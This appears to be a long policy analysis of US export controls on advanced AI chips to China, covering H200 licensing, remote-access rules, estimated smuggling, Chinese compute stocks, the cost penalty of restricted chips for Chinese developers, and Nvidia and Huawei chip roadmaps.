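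On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of each sale going to the US Treasury. Four days earlier, six senators had introduced a bill to block, for at least 30 months, sales of any chip more powerful than those already permitted. The administration went ahead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

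The new policy covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The B300 scores 54,000 because of its speed at 4 bits, and even a half-sized version like the proposed B30A would score about 27,000. The policy also applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a new Nvidia chip designed to fit just under the limits wouldn't qualify.

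BIS attached several conditions that limit quantity:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips.
- Production for China may not take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

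A Chinese company cannot outbid an American one, because the conditions on orders and factory capacity require Nvidia to serve the American customer first. The 50% cap also depends on American purchases of the same product, and American buyers have largely moved on to Blackwell chips, so the permitted number of H200s will probably stop growing while China's demand continues to rise.

The Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approved chips equal Huawei's entire 2026 output in computing power. Companies had applied for 3.4 million chips, nearly four times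 as many as were approved. Some may have asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts. Even so, the applications are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark in May 2026 that China had all the chips it needed.

Few of the approved chips reached the Chinese mainland. Beijing's National Development and Reform Commission reviews each purchase, and it let ByteDance and Tencent import about 10,000 H200s each. Other large internet companies got similar numbers. Tom's Hardware suggests that Beijing chose the figure to let leading laboratories train models while reserving the inference chip market for Chinese manufacturers. Ten thousand H200s running for three months at 40% utilisation could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nine times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. That many chips are useful for training, but far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users as well.

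On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Financial Express reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. At the H100's price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy only about 70,000 chips, and Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that Nvidia had 500,000 chips in inventory, so most of those in Hong Kong may not have been sold.

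Nvidia has not explained the halt or said whether it is permanent. Chinese companies had the money and the American licences to buy H200s, but their own government kept most of the chips out. Beijing could end this part of the shortage faster than anyone could build a memory factory. If it admitted all 600,000 chips, they would add two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

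### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese developers could also use American chips without importing them. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It was unclear whether the rule covered a Chinese company renting time on foreign-owned chips. Data centres spread across Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Many Chinese laboratories trained their models there, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in November 2026.

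Nobody seems to know how much computing power Chinese companies have rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because American cloud companies, which own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The lower figure is three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. At the upper figure, remote access would be by far the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies, and estimates of chips inside China would miss most of what these companies use.

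The US government tightened these rules twice in 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Exporters had doubted this because BIS had stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed the requirement. The guidance allowed data centres to keep using the chips they had "until further notice", and it did not mention rental.

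On 16 November, BIS announced a rule that directly addresses chip rental. The rule brings controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), and took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know is giving, or will give, Chinese companies access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million. Data centres that share work count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings.

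National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold. A developer with 758 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. The limit therefore allows a model of that size but rules out the much larger runs that Chinese laboratories need to keep up.

Exporters also have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless an American company will receive them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get around the limits of Chinese factories by having their own chip designs manufactured abroad.

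The restrictions give data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some. The restrictions don't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

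Daniel Nishball of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis told the Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Bankers were already reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. ByteDance was still willing to pay, but the bankers were no longer sure that Aolani could legally sell it the service. Chinese companies are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe instead, though industry insiders told the Journal that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

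### How many chips arrived illegally

Smuggling has probably added more to China's supply than any single licensing decision since 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is fairly secure because indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, while the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

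Even at the upper end of estimates, three or four years of smuggling brought in the equivalent of about 7% of Nvidia's 2026 production. The smuggled chips included enough H100s and Blackwells for training, and Chinese companies used them to build several large clusters. Insiders told the Journal that these still fell far short of the demand for training.

### Whether one laboratory can have enough

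Harithas argued at CSIS that national totals may not matter if China can gather enough chips in one place. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million (a heading in the same report gives China 4.8 million, but the figures under it add up to 4.6 million). He left out smuggled chips and rented foreign ones. His Chinese total can only be converted to a range of H100-equivalents, because he grouped chips of very different speeds.

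| Chips in the CSIS count | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.32 to 1 | 250,000 to 790,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and B20 | 1.9 million | 0.15 | 290,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 0.38 to 0.76 | 720,000 to 1.4 million |
| All | 4.6 million | | 1.3 to 2.5 million |

The true figure was probably near or below the bottom of this range. CSIS counted 1.9 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, so the CSIS count would require it to have made more than that in 2024. Epoch AI also says that the 300,000 H100-equivalents for which there is evidence of smuggling equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total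 to roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have used about 5% of that stock, and one of 500,000 about 27%. Harithas was right that China had enough chips to match the largest American cluster of the time, and perhaps the next one. But the largest American data centre has since grown well beyond 500,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million.

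To match Colossus 2, China would have needed more than 60% of all the AI chips it had at the end of 2025. Adding Huawei's production for 2026 lowers the share to about 40%. Those chips belong to many companies, most of which are using them to serve customers. They also come from several manufacturers whose hardware and software don't work together easily in a single training run.

Horinger is still large enough for serious training. It holds between about 107,000 and 213,000 chips, depending on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, which is more than the 100,000 chips Harithas used as his benchmark. At the 30% utilisation Huawei achieved with Pangu Ultra MoE, the whole site could do about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, more than 50 times DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Utilisation would probably be lower on so many chips, and a single developer would need the whole site to itself. Epoch AI expects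 Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

The most detailed evidence about how China divides its chips is a transcript that may not be genuine. Someone posted it in July 2026, and it appears to record a private investor meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held on 20 May. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. In the transcript, as Tom's Hardware describes it, Liang said he had hoped to get 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but was given only 16,000. He said Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies, and he expected the shortage to last around three years.

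According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the document is important because Liang's remarks are so specific. The 750,000 figure matches other reports of Huawei's plans, although a forger could have copied it from those reports. DeepSeek also paused a funding round days after the remarks spread, which suggests the company took the leak seriously.

If the transcript is genuine, it undermines the claim that higher spending is enough. DeepSeek was seeking investment at a valuation of about $71 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 each, 200,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost about $4 billion, less than 6% of that valuation. DeepSeek could plausibly have raised the money, but it got only 8% of the chips it wanted.

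The transcript is less damaging to the argument for concentration. Liang's 200,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s and take just over a quarter of the 750,000 he mentioned. Huawei and the Chinese government could have given DeepSeek that many by leaving other companies short, but they evidently weren't willing to. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. If that is true, at least one developer had three times DeepSeek's reported allocation, and the chips were going to several laboratories, whereas Harithas's argument requires them to go to one.

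### Rationing at DeepSeek and Moonshot

By late 2026 the shortage was affecting users. In mid-November DeepSeek began restricting its chatbot, including the length of the documents it would read. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company was moving computing power from users to training, and that it was already training V5 on Huawei's chips. Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model. In October it apologised for limiting use after an update to the model.

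Moonshot's limits are weaker evidence of a national shortage than DeepSeek's decision, because a popular release can overwhelm a company that has planned its capacity sensibly. DeepSeek turned away users in order to train a model, which it would have had little reason to do if it could have bought or rented more chips. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that work on new models had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power.

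## Who can afford to pay twice, and for how much of the work

A developer that gets slower chips has to use them for nearly everything it computes. The industry source doubled the price of a single $10 million final training run, which adds $10 million. Before such a run, engineers generate training data, train small models to test ideas, and train some models that the company never releases. If restricted chips make this work more expensive too, the total added cost is several times the source's $10 million.

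### The final run's share of the work

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had to disclose part of this when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents to estimate the share of each company's R&D compute that went into final training runs.

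The documents give total spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the usual cost formula to each released model's training compute, assuming chips as fast as the H800, rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, and 15 to 35% utilisation for most training. They compared each year's spending with the cost of models released about three months later, because a company pays for the computing before it releases the model. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

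| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share taken by final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12%. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the rest of the year. Chip rents in China may also have been higher than Denain and Wu assumed. At the $3.80 an hour that Ant Group paid for its fastest chip, the shares would still be below half, at about 22% for Z.ai and about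 40% for MiniMax.

Suppose the final run takes a tenth of R&D compute, roughly the proportion at OpenAI. A developer with a $10 million final run then spends $100 million on R&D compute. A cost penalty of 2 on all of it raises the bill to $200 million, so the extra cost is $100 million instead of $10 million. In general:

extra cost = (cost penalty − 1) × cost of final run ÷ final run's share of R&D compute

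At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the extra cost would be $44 million. A company that follows others should be closer to this figure than the leaders are, because it can see which ideas worked and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude model to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run, so they lose less time to communication on slow chips.

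### Work that depends more on memory

Unlike ordinary training, reinforcement learning uses much of its R&D compute to generate many attempts at each problem, which is inference. Software scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Utilisation is low during inference. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in one place and 1 to 10% in another. At 10% utilisation, each operation costs two and a half times as much as at 25%. Generating training data with an existing model and serving users are also inference.

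OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, on top of the $5 billion for R&D. In the same proportions, a developer with a $10 million final run would spend $104 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference, so doubling both costs would add $142 million. Research still takes most of the compute spending at companies with many paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of it went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

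But doubling everything overstates the penalty on inference, because a chip with slow arithmetic can still be good at generating text. To produce a token, the chip must read every parameter the token uses from memory. At 16 bits, a parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two FLOP, so each answer in progress needs one FLOP per byte read. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for many answers at the same time. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H100 can do about 300 FLOP and an H20 only 37.

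With fewer than 37 answers in progress, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is about a fifth faster because its memory is faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 answers and is nearly seven times as fast at 300. With models like DeepSeek-V3, the H20 stays ahead up to a larger number of answers, because each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. Each expert therefore handles only about one in 32 of the answers in progress, so it takes far more answers to keep the arithmetic units busy.

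Under IFP's cluster method, matching a B300 cluster's arithmetic with H20s costs about 6.4 times as much as the B300 cluster, but matching its memory bandwidth takes only two H20s per B300 and costs about 0.84 times as much. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the ratio is about 2.0 for arithmetic and 1.5 for memory bandwidth. If half of a $100 million R&D programme consisted of generating text on chips that did that work at no extra cost, doubling the cost of the rest would add $50 million, compared with $100 million if the cost of all the work doubled.

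Reading a user's prompt and adjusting the model's parameters still require a lot of arithmetic, so no developer can entirely avoid the penalty of slower accelerators. Fast memory is also the component Chinese chipmakers lack most.

### What American and Chinese companies spend

In December 2025, McGuire wrote that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027, with Chinese spending largely flat.

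Capital spending on AI infrastructure in China is instead forecast to rise 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to reach $193 billion in 2027, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report from the American research firm Rhodium Group. The report puts American data-centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion, a little under six times the Chinese figure. Its Chinese total includes Huawei and the state telecoms companies as well as the cloud companies, so the fall in the ratio from seven to six may partly reflect a difference in which companies are counted.

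Spending comparisons also have to account for how much computing each dollar buys. If Chinese hardware carries a penalty of 2, $139 billion buys as much computing as about $70 billion would in the United States, or about 9% of what American companies are buying. But data centres cost much less to build in China, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

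The gap in revenue is wider. Rhodium Group found that all of China's AI models had combined annual recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined figure OpenAI and Anthropic report (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Revenue from the Chinese companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's capital spending.

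A developer can spend far more than it earns if investors are willing to cover the difference. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and spent about $34 billion, including $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Chinese start-ups have much less investment to draw on. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stan.

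### ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups

The table shows the extra cost of a penalty of 2 at four scales. It compares each cost with ByteDance's 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion and with the $1.32 billion in cash that MiniMax (2026) reported for the end of June. The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for the computing that OpenAI has committed to buy in 2026.

| Computing to pay for | Extra cost at a penalty of 2 | Compared with ByteDance's yearly profit | Compared with MiniMax's cash |
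|---|---|---|---|
| The source's final run | $10 million | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| R&D compute for a developer with such a run | $100 million | 0.2% | 8% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 10% | 3.8 times |
| All OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 100% | 38 times |

The source was right that a $10 million run is "not a problem" for a company like Alibaba, and even the full $100 million programme would be a very small expense for ByteDance. ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, against about $25 billion in 2025, and roughly $100 billion in 2027 if business was good. It could pay the penalty on a research budget the size of OpenAI's in 2024 out of profit. On a budget of OpenAI's current size, the penalty alone would consume everything ByteDance earned last year.

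Alibaba can afford less extra spending. Its adjusted profit was 19.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. At that rate, an extra $5 billion would take more than 40% of its yearly profit.

MiniMax would struggle to pay double, even at a much smaller scale. It had an adjusted loss of $293 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $117 million. It spent $297 million on research and development in those six months and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. If three-quarters of that money went on computing, about the same as compute's share of its combined spending on R&D compute and staff in the first nine months of 2025, doubling the price of computing would add about $220 million every half-year. The company's cash would then last 15 months instead of 27. The doubling is hypothetical, since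 MiniMax already pays Chinese prices and may already bear some of the penalty.

Serving customers on more expensive chips would hurt MiniMax too. It keeps only 18 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of providing its services, so if that cost rose about 22%, it would have no gross profit left unless it raised prices. Anthropic keeps 85 cents, and would still keep 70 if its serving costs doubled.

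Z.ai is in a similar position, with revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and research and development spending of 2.1 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* reports that Bloomberg analysts think both start-ups lack the resources to compete with Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba.

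These half-year figures may understate the start-ups' strength, because their sales are growing so fast. By August, Z.ai's annual recurring revenue was $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about $130 million a month, nearly as much as it had earned in the whole first half. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's annual recurring revenue in August at $800 million. But by late November both companies' shares had fallen to around a tenth of their peaks, which makes it harder to pay for chips by selling more shares.

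DeepSeek falls between the giants and the listed start-ups. It raised $7 billion in its first funding round, about $3 billion of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash just weeks after closing its first $7 billion round*. By October it was seeking at least $11.9 billion more, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). The first $7 billion could pay for V3's $5.6 million training run many hundreds of times at double the cost, but it would cover only about seven weeks of OpenAI's computing at its 2026 rate.

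### How much of the penalty the state can pay

Stephen Wu argues that Chinese companies can afford the extra chips because electricity is cheap and hardware is subsidised. A large hardware subsidy would help much more than cheap electricity. For a cluster of Ascend 910Cs with a penalty of about 2.0, free electricity would lower the penalty only to about 1.75, while having the state pay half the price of the servers would lower it to about 1.4.

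Chinese state support goes mainly to hardware. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the German research institute MERICS, finds that the semiconductor industry gets more state support than any other part of the AI business. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips even if Beijing becomes more aggressive. Developers benefit indirectly when subsidies lower chip prices, but they still have to find money for their research.

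DeepSeek may be an exception. Its investors include the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the company as partly state-owned and says its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite it. The unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors quotes Liang as saying that the government "won't give me a single cent", as translated by the newsletter The Low Down. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* suggests that he was probably assuring investors he would manage their money carefully.

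### Whether the chip shortage explains the low spending

McGuire blames low Chinese spending on the chip shortage, and Tencent's spending is consistent with that. Its capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. When supplies improved in 2026, it spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

Prices are further evidence that, at least for the large companies, chips were a tighter limit than funds in 2026. The price of a smuggled B300 server more than tripled within months. If Chinese buyers had run out of money, weaker demand would have lowered prices.

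Money is getting tighter for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as they spend more. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus 69 billion yuan at Tencent and minus 34.5 billion at Alibaba. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, expects financing to be a more decisive constraint than chips in the long run.

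Negative cash flow doesn't prove that Chinese companies have reached a spending limit. Tencent's second-quarter cash flow would have been positive without its advance payments for computing power, and a company that pays in advance for scarce chips evidently still has cash or credit. Cash was similarly tight at the five largest American cloud companies, which borrowed a net $163 billion in six months, mostly through bonds. Chinese companies had borrowed little through bonds by September, so they may have room to borrow more. ByteDance has since signed a $29.6 billion loan agreement, and Alibaba has raised $10.2 billion by selling shares.

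Start-ups are limited by both chip supply and money. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint at the May meeting, but Stan also quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". If Washington and Beijing let Chinese companies buy every chip they wanted, ByteDance could spend several times what it spent in 2025, but DeepSeek would still need new investors or a richer partner to buy computing on OpenAI's scale.

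## Whether the penalty grows as leading training runs get larger

A Chinese company that can afford to pay double this year may not be able to in three years if training requirements keep doubling, as Bill Dally of Nvidia expected in 2023, and the chips sold outside the restrictions keep improving.

### A fixed penalty measured in months

Suppose the penalty stays at 2 and a Chinese developer always has the same budget as the American leader. It can then afford half the leader's current training compute, which is what the leader was using some months earlier. If leading training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

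delay = log(cost penalty) ÷ log(g)

At the growth rate of 4.2-fold a year that McGuire uses, a penalty of 2 puts the developer about six months behind, and a penalty of 5 about 13 months.

Newer data barely change this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which makes the delays 5 and 12 months. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold, so a penalty of 2 means a delay of 4.6 to 6 months.

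Growth may soon slow, however. Longer training runs have contributed about 1.4-fold a year, but extending them further will soon stop being worthwhile. Without that contribution, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The top laboratories have also been taking a rising share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI notes that once they have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

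The table converts some of the penalties estimated earlier into months at each of these rates.

| Chip | Cost penalty | Delay at 5-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.45 | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Ascend 910C | 2.0 | 5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Ascend 910C, low utilisation | 2.7 | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| H20 | 6.4 | 14 months | 17 months | 24 months |

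Slower growth in the leader's training compute lengthens the delay, because each doubling took the leader more time, but it lowers the extra cost of keeping up. Dally's rapid doubling therefore makes keeping up more expensive for a Chinese developer, but shortens the delay if the developer accepts falling behind.

The cost of leading training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading run cost $10 million in 2023, one three years later would cost about $430 million, and a twofold penalty would add $430 million instead of $10 million. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100, that much computation would cost about $1 billion, so doubling the price would add another $1 billion.

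Assuming equal budgets is generous to the Chinese developer. If it had a sixth of the leader's budget, roughly the ratio of Chinese to American investment in data centres, a penalty of 2 would leave it with a twelfth of the leader's computing power. It would then be about 18 months behind, 13 because of the smaller budget and five because of the chips.

### When other buyers' chips keep improving

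Those delays stay constant only if the penalty does. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. The sample includes some restricted chips, such as the H20, so the estimate only approximates the growth for unrestricted buyers.

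If a restricted buyer's price-performance stood still while everyone else's improved at this rate, the penalty would multiply by 2.2 in two years and by 4.9 in four, so a penalty of 2 would become 4.4 and then 9.9. With leading training compute growing fivefold a year, each year without better chips would add about three months to the delay, which would rise from 5 months to 11 after two years and 17 after four.

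Cost grows faster, because the rising penalty multiplies a training bill that is also rising. After three years, the run that costs an unrestricted developer $430 million would cost the restricted one about $2.8 billion.

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made a similar projection. He assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and that restricted buyers get nothing better than 2020 hardware, the year of Nvidia's A100. The penalty is then

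cost penalty = 2^((year − 2020) ÷ 2.1)

The cost penalty is a factor of nearly 4 in 2024, about 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2027. A leading run that cost $280 million in 2024 would have cost a restricted developer about $1 billion. Scharre called these estimates an upper bound, since China's own chips would improve, but he ignored the engineering problems of using many old chips.

The rules did not keep restricted buyers at the level of the A100. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 bought in 2023 supplied about 65% as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought in 2025. The H20, the best legal chip under the 2023 rules, supplied only 32% as much. Then in January 2026 Washington allowed sales of the H200. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare the best Nvidia chip legally on sale to China with the best one elsewhere, counting only the price of the chips.

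| Period | Chip on sale to China | Best Nvidia chip elsewhere | Penalty on chip prices | Delay at 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | H20 | H100 | 2.9 | 8 months |
| Late 2024 | H20 | GB200 | 5.4 | 13 months |
| Third quarter of 2025 | H20 | GB300 | 7.3 | 15 months |
| 2026, under licence | H200 | GB300 | 2.3 | 6 months |

The penalty rose two and a half times in about 18 months while the legal chip stayed the same. That is faster than 49% a year because price-performance improves in spurts. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A single licensing decision then cut the penalty by two-thirds.

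The GB300 figures use its speed at 4 bits. At 8 bits, its performance score is a third lower, which would reduce the penalty to about 4.8 for the H20 and 1.6 for the H200. The H200 figure is close to IFP's estimate of 1.45 for a whole cluster. The H200 may also cost Chinese buyers more than American ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that chips passing through the United States on the way to China faced a 25% tariff, which would raise the H200's penalty from 2.3 to 2.9 if Nvidia passed it on in full.

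The penalty also depends on the competitor. Google's TPU v6e, a chip it designs for itself, delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because Google pays close to production cost, without Nvidia's profit margin. A Chinese developer with H200s would face a penalty of 2.3 against a competitor that buys GB300s, but nearly 6 against Google.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and the chips are now two generations behind its leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Even if sales resumed, the penalty would start to grow again, because the January 2026 policy excludes chips released later.

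### The Nvidia and Huawei roadmaps

A Chinese buyer without access to Nvidia's chips can also upgrade over time, because Huawei's chips are improving. McGuire compared the plans that both companies published in 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI similarly expects the ratio to rise from about 7 in 2026 to 17.5 in 2027. The 2027 figure matches Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits divided by the Ascend 950's 2 petaFLOP/s.

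These forecasts relied on a timetable that has since changed. In September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT, the training version of its next chip, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The table shows Huawei's latest plans alongside Nvidia's chips. Rubin's speeds and memory bandwidth are for the version sold in eight-chip servers and reflect Nvidia's October cut to its specifications, as reported in *Nvidia пришлось урезать характеристики ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia Rubin* (2026).

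| Chip | Release | Speed at 8 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Speed at 4 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026–27 | 16 | 34 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

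If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin will be about eight times as fast at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision. This gap is half what McGuire and Epoch AI forecast, but it is wider than the current one between the B300 and the 950DT. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits and nearly 7 times as fast at 4 bits. Rubin's memory bandwidth is less than twice the 960DT's.

Nvidia has had trouble with its own schedule. It dropped a four-die version of Rubin Ultra, the chip after Rubin, because of packaging problems, according to Schilling in *Probleme beim Packaging*. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reports that circuit-board problems have delayed the chip's new rack. Rubin itself may not ship in large numbers until the first half of 2027 because the latest high-bandwidth memory is scarce, according to industry sources cited in 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音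 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*.

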